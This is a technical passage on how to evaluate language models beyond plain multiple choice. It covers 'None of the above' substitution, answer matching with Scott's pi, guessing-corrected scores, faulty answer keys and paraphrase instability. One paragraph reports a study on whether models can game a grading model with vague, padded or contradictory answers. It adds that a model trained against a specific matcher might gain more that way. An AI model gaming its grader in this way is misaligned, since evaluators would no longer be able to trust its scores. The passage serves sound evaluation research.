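GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% on the altered MMLU questions is hard to explain by memorisation, because a model that had lost its memorised answer and was guessing would get about 25%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is rarely right and avoid it. That would explain the score, but it would also mean that the test partly measures a test-taking habit.

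People find these questions harder too. In an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was the right answer. That drop isn't evidence that the students had memorised the original questions. Students can pick the best of four options just by comparing them, but to choose "None of the above" they have to judge whether each of the other options is wrong.

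In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options, and then replaced the right option with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose it 60.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 22.6%. When the researchers presented the options one at a time, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the right ones but rejected only 73.0% of the wrong ones. A model can therefore choose the right option in every order without identifying the other options as false.

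A tendency to avoid "None of the above" is also part of the explanation. Tam and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B extra training on questions that included this option. Its score on questions where the option was right doubled from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%. The training seems to have changed how often the model chose the option more than it changed the model's knowledge. It also made the model choose the option too often, which lowered its score from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "None of the above" was wrong.

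Current models still sometimes choose a wrong option when the right one is missing. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. They counted failures only on questions that a model had solved in every one of several runs with the right option present. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%.

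The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions mentioned that possibility, Gemini 3 Flash failed on 9.1% of the questions it had already solved, compared with 31.2% when they mentioned only the penalty for a wrong answer. The model's knowledge was the same both times, so missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures under the second wording. Changing the size of the penalty had almost no effect.

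The remaining failures may instead occur because the model solved the original question by trying each option in an equation or by eliminating the implausible ones. Neither method requires it to work out the answer first.

### Precision and recall

In Bedi and colleagues' version, "None of the other answers" is always right, so a model can score 100% by choosing it every time, without any medical knowledge. Raman and colleagues avoided this by replacing the right option in only 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and a wrong option in the rest. A model that always chooses the replacement then scores 25% on a four-option test.

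They also hid the questions and showed only the altered options. Reasoning models chose "No other option is correct" 55.82% of the time and other models 30.05%, although it was right only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question. If they also favor that option when they are unsure of a medical answer, this may partly explain why their scores dropped less on MedQA.

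In another experiment, the models first reasoned about the question alone and then received the altered options. Their accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than when they were given the question and the original options together. This comparison changes both the options and when the models received them, so the replacement may not account for the whole drop. But only a quarter of the questions lost their right option, so the average dilutes the effect of the replacement. If those questions accounted for all of a 15-point drop, accuracy on them would have fallen by 60 points.

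Precision and recall help to explain such a drop. Precision is the share of the model's "no other option" answers that are right. Recall is how often the model chooses "no other option" when that is the right answer. Choosing the option too often lowers precision, and choosing it too rarely lowers recall.

DeepSeek R1 70B, a Llama model trained on R1's output, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.58. It chose the replacement only 6% of the time when another option was right, so it was not simply picking the replacement as a trick answer, but it missed 42% of the cases where the replacement was right. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, had a precision of 0.21 and a recall of 0.36. It chose the replacement about as often when the replacement was wrong (37%) as when it was right, so its choice did not indicate whether the replacement was right.

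Precision also depends on how often the replacement is the right answer. DeepSeek R1 70B's figures imply that the replacement was right in about 37% of the questions scored, not 25%. At 25%, the same behaviour would give a precision of about 0.76.

Low recall alone can't separate reluctance from ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the answer will also tend to pick a distractor. The rotation results help to separate them. Suppose the evaluator replaces the right option in 50 physics questions and a distractor in the other 150. The model had passed all four rotations on 23 of the 50, and it now chooses the replacement on 14 of those 23. When the evaluator adds a sentence saying that the right answer may be missing, the model chooses the replacement on 20 of the 23.

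If the model wrongly chooses the replacement about as often as before on the other 150 questions, reluctance probably explains six of the nine misses. On the other three, the model may have been picking the best of four options without knowing that the others were wrong.

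## Asking for an answer without options

Replacing the right option still leaves the model other options to compare. An evaluator can instead remove all the options and ask for a free response, an answer the model writes itself. The model then can't use the options as clues, and a blind guess will rarely be right. But the evaluator has to decide whether an answer in the model's own words is correct.

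### Why picking is easier than producing

A model only has to rate the right option above the others to pick it, but without options it has to find an answer among everything it could write. Chandak and colleagues compare both tasks with verification, judging whether a single proposed answer is right. A model that could always verify answers could also pick the right option by checking each in turn. But a model that can pick the right option may not be able to verify answers, as the results with "None of the above" showed.

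Producing an answer is usually harder than verifying one when only one answer is right, but it can be easier when there are many right answers. For example, naming a drug that lowers blood pressure is easier than judging whether an obscure drug does.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on factual questions in several languages, with and without answer options. The model got 46.9% right without options and 75.8% when the prompt listed the right answer with three distractors. It got 42.2% when the prompt listed only the distractors, so the gain came from seeing the right answer rather than from seeing what an answer should look like.

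Wen and colleagues then set half of the model's parameters to zero, a way to reduce the computation models need. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, the share that the reduced model could answer only when given options was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer was typically still the third or fourth most likely. Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the drop in Swahili performance from 23.5 points to 5.5. A wrong free response therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the answer.

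### How answer matching works

Answer matching means grading a free response by having a second model compare it with a reference answer. The evaluator first selects questions that make sense without options and have only one right answer. "Which of the following is true?" fails the first condition, and "Name a gas found in air" fails the second. Chandak and colleagues had a language model rate the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, and about 5,500 passed. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of 800 of these and agreed that 493 were suitable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, the annotators kept 126.

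The tested model then answers each question without seeing the options. The second model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns 1 if the response matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Chandak and colleagues' instructions require a response to contain at least as much information as the reference. It can be more specific, such as "Labrador" where the reference is "dog", and a number must be within 1% of the reference. The second model needs no knowledge of the subject, because it only checks whether two answers mean the same thing.

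The boiling-point question should have "and why?" added to it when it is used without options. As worded, it is only about how the boiling point on the mountain compares with the one at sea level, but the reference would be option C, "It is lower, because the air presses less hard on the water." The reply "It's lower" would answer the question but fail to match the reference. Shortening the reference to "lower" would give credit to a model that would give a lack of oxygen as the cause.

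Wen and colleagues' study has a similar problem. When they asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the reduced model answered "the 15th century". They treat the second answer as incorrect, but 1427 is in the 15th century, so the answer is vague but not false, and the question doesn't specify how precise it should be.

### Agreement with correct grading

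To test a grading method, researchers compare its verdicts with correct ones. The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that agree, but this can flatter a useless grader. If a model gets 70% of the questions right, a grader that accepts everything will agree with the correct verdicts 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues use Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

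P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected by chance. It equals m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of the two graders' shares of accepted answers. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than chance. The grader that accepts everything gets −0.18.

Suppose a physics teacher grades the physics model's 200 free responses and accepts 94, or 47%. A matching model accepts 98 and agrees with the teacher on 192, so the observed agreement P_o is 0.96. The average acceptance rate m is 0.48, which puts the agreement expected by chance, P_e, at about 0.50. Scott's π is therefore 0.92.

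Chandak and colleagues first tested this on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems where a program can check the answers. They compared the program's verdicts on free responses from Qwen2.5-7B with other ways of scoring the same model:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
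| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text | 0.07 |

A very small model given the reference answer graded much better than a very large one without it. The average score isn't enough to evaluate a grading method. Judging options separately put the tested model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often counted different questions as correct.

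The comparison with multiple choice is a little unfair. The matching models graded the same responses as the program, while multiple choice required the tested model to answer again. Two free responses to the same question won't always agree either, so part of the difference between 0.97 and 0.26 would probably appear with any second attempt. Still, 85% of the disagreements were questions the model got right with options and wrong without them, as we would expect if the options help.

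For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no program can check the answers, two of the researchers graded responses from four models by hand. When recent large models compared responses with the reference answer, they agreed with the human graders about as consistently as the humans agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference did worse, and over 80% of the errors by the strongest of them came from accepting wrong answers. The method depends on recent models, since Llama 2 7B, from 2023, matched answers poorly.

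Raw agreement between two grading models is harder to interpret. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two models agreed on 96.6% of free responses to questions about partly corrupted inputs. But in some conditions only 3–9% of the responses were right, so two graders that rejected nearly everything would usually agree. If both accepted 6% of responses and agreed on 94%, Scott's π, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be only 0.47.

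### What matching costs and where it fails

Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models on the two benchmarks and found that using DeepSeek V3 as a second model to match answers cost no more than multiple choice. Using the smaller Llama 4 Scout could cost less. Models write longer responses when they see options, because they often solve the problem first and then start again or check each option if their result isn't listed.

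Losing questions is a bigger drawback. The filtering removed more than half of the questions, many of them in law, psychology and history. Science and mathematics make up a larger share of the remaining test, so an evaluator should compare scores with and without options on the same remaining questions.

Some questions have several valid answers, which the evaluator would have to list. Matching works poorly for tasks such as translation or writing a proof, where good answers can differ completely. Reference answers can also go out of date, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives an example in which a grader rejects a correct answer for this reason.

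A model could also get undeserved credit from the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that vague, padded or contradictory answers generally didn't raise scores, although one small matcher was far too lenient. The study used fixed instructions to produce these answers, so a model trained to score well with a particular matcher might gain more from such answers.

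### Lower scores and changed rankings

On GPQA Diamond, Chandak and colleagues found that scores dropped by over 20% without options, and the best model they tested got 60%. More recent models do better. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that its best model scored 91% with options and 77% without on a subset of the same benchmark. The average for 11 models fell from 66% to 51%.

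Rankings also changed in Chandak and colleagues' comparison when models had to write their answers. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that moved up are ones that companies optimise for conversation. Changing the matcher made no significant difference to the rankings.

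Removing the options doesn't always change how models rank. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge with six options per question, found the same order among its three leading models in both formats. They scored 78–80% with options and 71–73% without.

The drop was much larger in a study of medical exams. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 questions, and the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Individual models lost between 24 and 40 points. Grading errors probably explain little of this, since a medical expert agreed with the grader on 49 of 50 answers.

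But Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question in their three exam sets, including those that depend on their options, so some of the lost points may come from questions that have no single right answer without them. The models may also have reasoned less in one format than in the other. MedGemma 27B, a medical model with one of the largest drops, used about 1,600 tokens per question with options and about 180 without. These counts include the question itself, so 180 tokens left little room for reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but short responses could also explain the drop.

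### How much of the gap is guessing

A model should score higher with options even if it ignores everything they say, because it can guess. Suppose it can answer a share A_FT of the questions in free text. With k options, it should get those right and guess 1/k of the rest correctly:

expected score = A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k

Raman and colleagues subtract this from A_MC, the actual score with options, and call the result exploitation:

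E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k

The physics model scored 62% with options and 47% without them, when the teacher graded its answers. E is therefore (0.62 − 0.25) − 0.47 × 0.75 = 0.0175, or about 0.02. The model got 30 fewer questions right without options, and guessing on the 106 it couldn't answer would account for about 26.5 of those. The remaining 3.5 are well within the noise on a test of this size.

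The same calculation separates the two invented models that both scored 62%. The one that could answer 99 questions without guessing would score 49.5% without options, so its E would be about 0. The one that could answer 48 without guessing and narrow each of the others to two options would score 24%, so its E would be 0.19. The physics model looks much more like the first. The second model's high E comes from real but partial knowledge, so "exploitation" is a somewhat misleading name for E.

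Applied to the published averages, the formula gives very different results:

| Study | Options | With options | Without | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ORQA*, three leading models (midpoints) | 6 | 79% | 72% | 0.02 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 11 models | 4 | 66% | 51% | 0.03 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, 12 models | 4 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 0.19 |

Guessing accounts for most of the gap in the first two studies, but for only about 12 of the 31 points in the medical study. The average can hide differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, E is about 0.08 for the best scores.

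Guessing also explains a result that Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret as a weakness of small models. On average, each company's larger model scored 10.1 points higher than its smaller one with options and 13.4 points higher without. On a four-option test, guessing shrinks any difference in knowledge by a quarter, which would reduce a 13.4-point gap to 10.05.

### Showing the options after the reasoning

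To find out when options help, Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied how they presented the questions. In one version, the models saw the question and options together and then reasoned. In another, they reasoned about the question alone before seeing the options and picking one. A third version had no options.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options from the start than when they saw none. Blind guessing adds at most 25 points on four-option questions, so it can't explain the whole gap. Strict grading may explain part of it, because software compared the free responses with the reference as numbers or formulas and could have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form.

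A model might also work out a slightly wrong answer and then choose the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the same habit led to a wrong option. A question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The right answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's share, about 2.88 J/K, and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K. Anyone who saw only the chosen letter would look for a mistake that leads to 3.2. Raman and colleagues also found that a wrong choice is often misleading about what went wrong.

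The researchers conclude that multiple choice is a good proxy for performance without options, provided that the model reasons only before it sees them. This is attractive for evaluators because grading stays simple. But the evidence is mainly from models that can reply with a single letter once they see the options. Reasoning models start reasoning again at that point, so they don't meet the condition. Qwen3 was useful because the researchers could turn its reasoning off when they showed it the options.

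The second step can also lower a model's score, because some models reached the right answer and then chose the wrong option. To allow for this, Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if either the free response or the later choice was right. They recommend reporting reasoning and selection separately.

### Six video benchmarks

Piercy and colleagues also used their six video benchmarks to study the format and the timing of the options. They tested Gemini 3.6 Flash directly, as well as three agents, which search a video in steps by choosing clips or frames to inspect. These are the results in per cent for one of the agents, a proprietary system called Gaia:

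| Benchmark | Chance | Options, no video | Options from the start | Free response, Claude judge | Free response, GPT judge | Free response matched to an option | Options at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 42.2 | 85.5 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 44.4 | 81.0 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 72.8 | 80.8 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 38.3 | 82.3 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
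| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 42.7 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 64.1 | 70.9 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 27.7 | 67.8 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 47.2 | 66.6 |

Without the video, Gaia and Gemini both beat chance on all six benchmarks. Gemini kept an average of 29% of its above-chance score, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. Some questions can be answered by comparing their wording with the options. For example, one on EgoSchema asks which two materials someone uses to stir paint, and only one of the five options names two. Other questions test general knowledge, such as which floor of a building the Shibuya Sky observation deck is on.

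The scoring software could have hidden this problem. When Gemini answered without the video, QBench-Video's official scorer gave it 17.3%, far below chance, because the scorer rejected answer letters in parentheses. A more tolerant scorer gave the same responses 50.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini each judged the free responses by comparing them with the text of the right option and rating them from 0 to 100. Piercy and colleagues counted answers rated 80 or more as correct. The two judges' results differed by up to 11.9 points on the same answers, and neither judge was consistently stricter. Changing the cut-off had a larger effect. Averaged over all systems, benchmarks and judges, multiple-choice scores were higher than free-response scores by 13.0 points with a cut-off of 50, 29.1 with 80 and 42.2 with 90.

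The gap depends so much on the cut-off that it is a poor measure of how much the systems understood. EgoSchema is the clearest case. The judges gave Gaia's free responses 18.2% or 24.2%, but the score was 72.8% when another model matched each response to the closest option. The correct options in EgoSchema often summarize a whole video, and a response can point to the correct one without including enough of its details to score 80.

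### Options at the last step

Piercy and colleagues also let the agents search the video without options and showed them the options only when it was time to answer. Across three agents and six benchmarks, scores stayed within 3.4 points of those the agents got when they had the options from the start. For Gaia, showing the options only at the end closed 79–100% of the gap between free-response and multiple-choice scores.

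The near-equal scores are good evidence that the agents didn't need the options to guide their search. Showing the agents the options halfway through did make them look for clips more often and inspect individual frames less, but they didn't stop earlier or look at different parts of the video.

The agents had not necessarily found the answers before they saw the options. At the last step, an agent can compare the options with its notes, eliminate some options, or use the clues that helped it answer without the video. On Video-MME v2, Gaia scored 66.6% when it chose an option itself, but 47.2% when another model matched its free response to one. The matching model found no suitable option for 8.9% of the responses, which counted as wrong. Even if all of those had been right, the score would have been only 56.1%. The options therefore seem to have helped Gaia reach answers that its free responses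 didn't contain.

This also limits Raman and colleagues' advice. Delaying the options keeps them out of the search, but it doesn't necessarily lower the score to what the model would get without them. To measure that, the evaluator still needs free responses, graded by a method that agrees with human graders.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in an answer key distort scores in every format, because free responses are usually graded against the same key. Piercy and colleagues hired 34 annotators to recheck LVBench's 1,549 questions. The annotators wrote their own answers and noted where the evidence appeared in the video before they saw the official answer. They excluded 19 questions as unanswerable and changed the answer to 313 of the other 1,530, or 20.5%.

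The annotators chose a different existing option in 94 of the 313 cases, or 6% of the questions. In the other 219, they rewrote the text of the answer, and some of those changes may have been small. So the changes don't mean that a fifth of the original answers were wrong. If a fifth had been wrong, a model that always gave the true answer could have scored at most 79.5% on the old key, and Gemini scored 84.1%.

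The new key still changed which system came first. On the 1,530 questions, Gaia rose from 82.2% to 86.3%, passing Gemini, which rose from 84.1% to 84.9%. Without the video, Gaia gained 1.3 points and Gemini gained 1.1.

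## Rephrasing the question

An evaluator can also paraphrase the question, changing its wording but not its meaning, and keep the same options and answer key. If the physics model understood the original questions, it should do about as well on the paraphrases. If it had memorised the text of the test, or had linked particular words to particular answers, its score could fall.

The results of rephrasing a question are easy to misread because a careless paraphrase can change what the question asks, and many models change some of their answers even when an evaluator sends the same text twice.

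### Making the rewordings

The evaluator first decides what to vary. The original boiling-point question reads: "A pot of water boils in the open air at the top of a high mountain. How does its boiling point compare with the boiling point at sea level?" Here are four ways to change it:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A pan of water boils outdoors on the summit of a tall mountain. How does its boiling point compare with the boiling point at sea level? |
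| Grammar | How does the boiling point of a pot of water in the open air at the top of a high mountain compare with the boiling point at sea level? |
| Register | I'm up a big mountain, boiling a pot of water outside. How's its boiling point compare with down at sea level? |
| Instruction | The question stays the same, but "Reply with a single letter" becomes "Give only the letter of the right option". |

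Researchers usually have a language model write the rewordings, because large tests have too many questions to rewrite by hand. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and left the answer options unchanged.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, changed the vocabulary and grammar of questions separately. To change the vocabulary, they had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms and list every replacement. To change the grammar, they used a parser to find which changes a sentence allowed, such as making an active sentence passive. The model then made one of those changes and kept the words.

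After checking the rewordings, the evaluator runs the original and each reworded version several times with the same settings and compares the answers question by question.

### Checking meaning and difficulty

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change to a question if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to find it. A language model judged samples of every kind of change, and three experts labelled samples of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. All the crucial information was still there in 99.8% of the judged cases.

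Their rule doesn't cover added information. Suppose a paraphrase of the boiling-point question says "at the top of a high mountain, where the air is thin". The right option is still C and nothing is missing, but the question now hints at the reason. Romanou and colleagues also note that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier for other models, because the rewriting makes the language more standard. In that case, the test would understate how much wording matters.

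A judge model can also approve a bad paraphrase. In *perturber*, a software tool for rewording test questions, Tran (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether pairs of texts had the same meaning. The judge accepted 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning and 15% of those meant to change the content. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran also measures how many characters changed, since a judge could get a perfect record by approving nearly identical texts.

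Technical terms are a particular problem. In one example from Kostić and colleagues, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs". The vocabulary version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and the distractor "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knows Maslow's theory might still find the answer, but the question no longer tests whether they know the theory's name. The rewriting model had instructions to keep specialist terms, but the study reports no human check that it did.

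Lunardi and colleagues checked their paraphrases indirectly. Models gave more distinct answers to a question as the researchers added paraphrases of it, and the researchers took this as support for the quality of the paraphrases. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so the number would also have risen with bad paraphrases. Average accuracy was also the same, 54%, on the first and fifth paraphrases. This suggests that the two were about equally difficult, but it doesn't show that either matched the original question. The researchers call for manual checks.

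For a test of 200 questions, two people who know the subject can read every paraphrase next to its original and mark anything added or lost. On a larger test they can check a sample, along with any question that several models got right only in its original wording. If unrelated models all fail the same paraphrase, a likely cause is a flaw in the paraphrase.

### How far scores fall

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on almost 16,000 MMLU questions. On average, the models lost 7.72 points when the vocabulary changed and 1.64 when the grammar changed. The difference between the two kinds of change was smaller on SQuAD, a reading test where the model finds the answer in a passage. Scores based on word overlap with the right answer fell by 3.38 points for vocabulary and 2.72 for grammar. The researchers conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp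 of language.

The grammar result is fairly favorable to the models, which kept most of their score when only the sentence structure changed. The vocabulary result is harder to interpret because part of the 7.72 points may come from changes like "Ladder of necessities", which affected the options as well as the question.

Romanou and colleagues found smaller losses from paraphrasing on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points and six open models lost between 0 and 1.2, but GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66. Every model lost more from typos and other damage to individual words, between 6.5 and 9.4 points for the most harmful change of this kind.

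Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on six benchmarks. To see whether models did better on the original wording, they built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, choosing the original or one of its paraphrases at random for each question. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original than on the mixed versions, five did about the same and one did worse.

Contamination could explain such an advantage, because a model that has memorised a question may get it wrong when it is reworded. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this explanation because more models lost points on the older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. But the correlation with benchmark age was weak (−0.33) and not significant across only six benchmarks.

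### Rankings and model size

According to Kostić and colleagues, Mizrahi and colleagues showed in 2024 that paraphrasing only the instructions could change which of two models scored higher. Researchers have since argued for testing models with several prompts. Newer studies find that rewording usually preserves the broad ranking of models but can change the order of those with similar scores.

In Lunardi and colleagues' study, Kendall's tau between the models' rankings on original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. With 34 models, a tau of 0.9 means about 28 of the 561 pairs of models switched order. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so losing a few points could hardly reorder the whole list.

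Kostić and colleagues found almost no change in the MMLU ranking, with a tau of 0.98 for vocabulary and 0.99 for grammar. The rankings were less stable on SQuAD (0.93 and 0.87) and on AMEGA, a test of clinical reasoning (0.89 and 0.87). They attribute this to the tasks' complexity. Test size may also matter, since they used 1,000 questions from SQuAD and AMEGA has only 135. On a small test, a few chance changes can reorder two similar models.

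*Brittlebench* seems to contradict these results, because a single change to the text altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. But this figure counts any swap in rank, however small, and includes typos and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt changed the rankings most.

Reporting only a model's best score can hide how much its scores vary. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine models on exam questions while varying the prompt, the order of the options and the random seed. Yi-1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B had similar best scores, 71.1% and 72.4%, but their worst scores were 60.6% and 68.8%.

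The evidence on model size is mixed. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points than smaller ones on MMLU when the vocabulary changed (a correlation of 0.84), but less on SQuAD and AMEGA. On MMLU, small models have less to lose because they start closer to chance. The retained share, R, corrects for this. These values follow from the published scores:

| Model | Original score | Points lost (vocabulary) | R |
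|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 0.84 |

By this measure, the larger model in each family did as well as the smaller one or slightly better. The claim that larger models are more fragile on MMLU therefore depends on counting raw points.

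Nalbandyan and colleagues also found no reliable link between model size and stability. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, using 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. They suggest that training and reasoning methods matter more than size.

### Changes that cancel out

Rewording, like reordering, can change many answers without affecting the average score. In one of Tran's examples, swapping easily confused words barely changed the score of any model tested, although about fifty of each model's answers changed.

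Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured such changes closely in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of test questions. This is irrelevant context rather than paraphrase, because the wording of the questions didn't change, but their measures would work equally well for paraphrases.

For each question, the researchers estimate the model's chance of answering correctly, s, by asking repeatedly. They compare the chance without added text, s(0), with the average over M different added texts:

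Δ = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(M)] / M − s(0)

The instability of the model on a test of N questions is the average size of this change, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Suppose a test has two questions. The model's chance of being right falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on one and rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on the other. The average change is 0, but the instability is 0.3, or 30 points.

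The results for GPT-5.5, without reasoning, were:

| Benchmark | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.9% | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-5.5 was one of the steadier models. Its overall accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points, but its chance of being right rose or fell noticeably on some questions. Mistral Large 3's overall accuracy fell by 3.6 points, but it lost an average of 47.3 points on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions.

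The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on average, so the questions themselves probably did not cause the changes. Models were somewhat more likely to change on questions where they were initially uncertain. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

### The noise floor

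Models often generate text partly at random, so two runs of the same test can give different answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites evidence that answers can still vary when this randomness is turned off and the model always outputs the most likely token. The noise floor is the amount of change an evaluator would measure even if the rewording or added text had no effect.

Instability measures the size of a score change and ignores its direction, so random variation alone makes it greater than zero on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without added text. If an evaluator asks it 20 times each way, the two scores will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average.

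Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise floor from 20 unchanged runs of each question. They draw answers at random from these runs, label some "without added text" and the rest "with added text", and calculate the instability. Any instability must be noise, since all the answers came from the same prompt. They repeat the draw many times and subtract the average from the measured instability. The figures in the table include this correction.

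Overall scores usually change little when a test is repeated without changes. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the highest and lowest scores in five runs of the same test differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points. But these differences don't show how many individual answers changed.

Nalbandyan and colleagues measured that with a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. They compared ten different prompts with five repeats of one prompt at a fairly random setting:

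| Model | MATH, ten prompts | MATH, same prompt | MMLU-Pro, ten prompts | MMLU-Pro, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.8% | 68.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 68.6% | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.5% | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 58.3% | 68.3% | 49.1% | 92.5% |

On the competition problems in MATH, rewording the prompt changed the first three models' answers about as much as running the same prompt again. Someone who saw only the results for the ten prompts might have attributed the variation to the wording.

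On MMLU-Pro, different prompts reduced agreement, especially for Qwen2 7B. But the prompts varied in more than wording. Some told the model to think step by step, and one told it to reply with only a single letter. The single-letter prompt sharply lowered every model's score, probably because it left no room for reasoning. To study wording alone, an evaluator should keep such instructions the same.

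Romanou and colleagues express sensitivity as a share of variance. They split the variation in a model's results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

They call the within-question share of the total "brittleness". It was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They acknowledge that this figure includes run-to-run noise, because they ran each version only once, and is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the changes to the text.

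### The physics test in other words

Suppose the evaluator rewords all 200 physics questions and the model's score falls from 62% to 57%. The retained share is (57 − 25) / (62 − 25) = 0.86. Question by question, the results are:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 102 | 22 | 124 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 64 | 76 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

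*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calculates separate flip rates for answers that were right and wrong before rephrasing. Here, 22 of the 124 right answers became wrong (18%) and 12 of the 76 wrong answers became right (16%). The paper uses the majority answer over several paraphrases, so the rates depend less on any one paraphrase.

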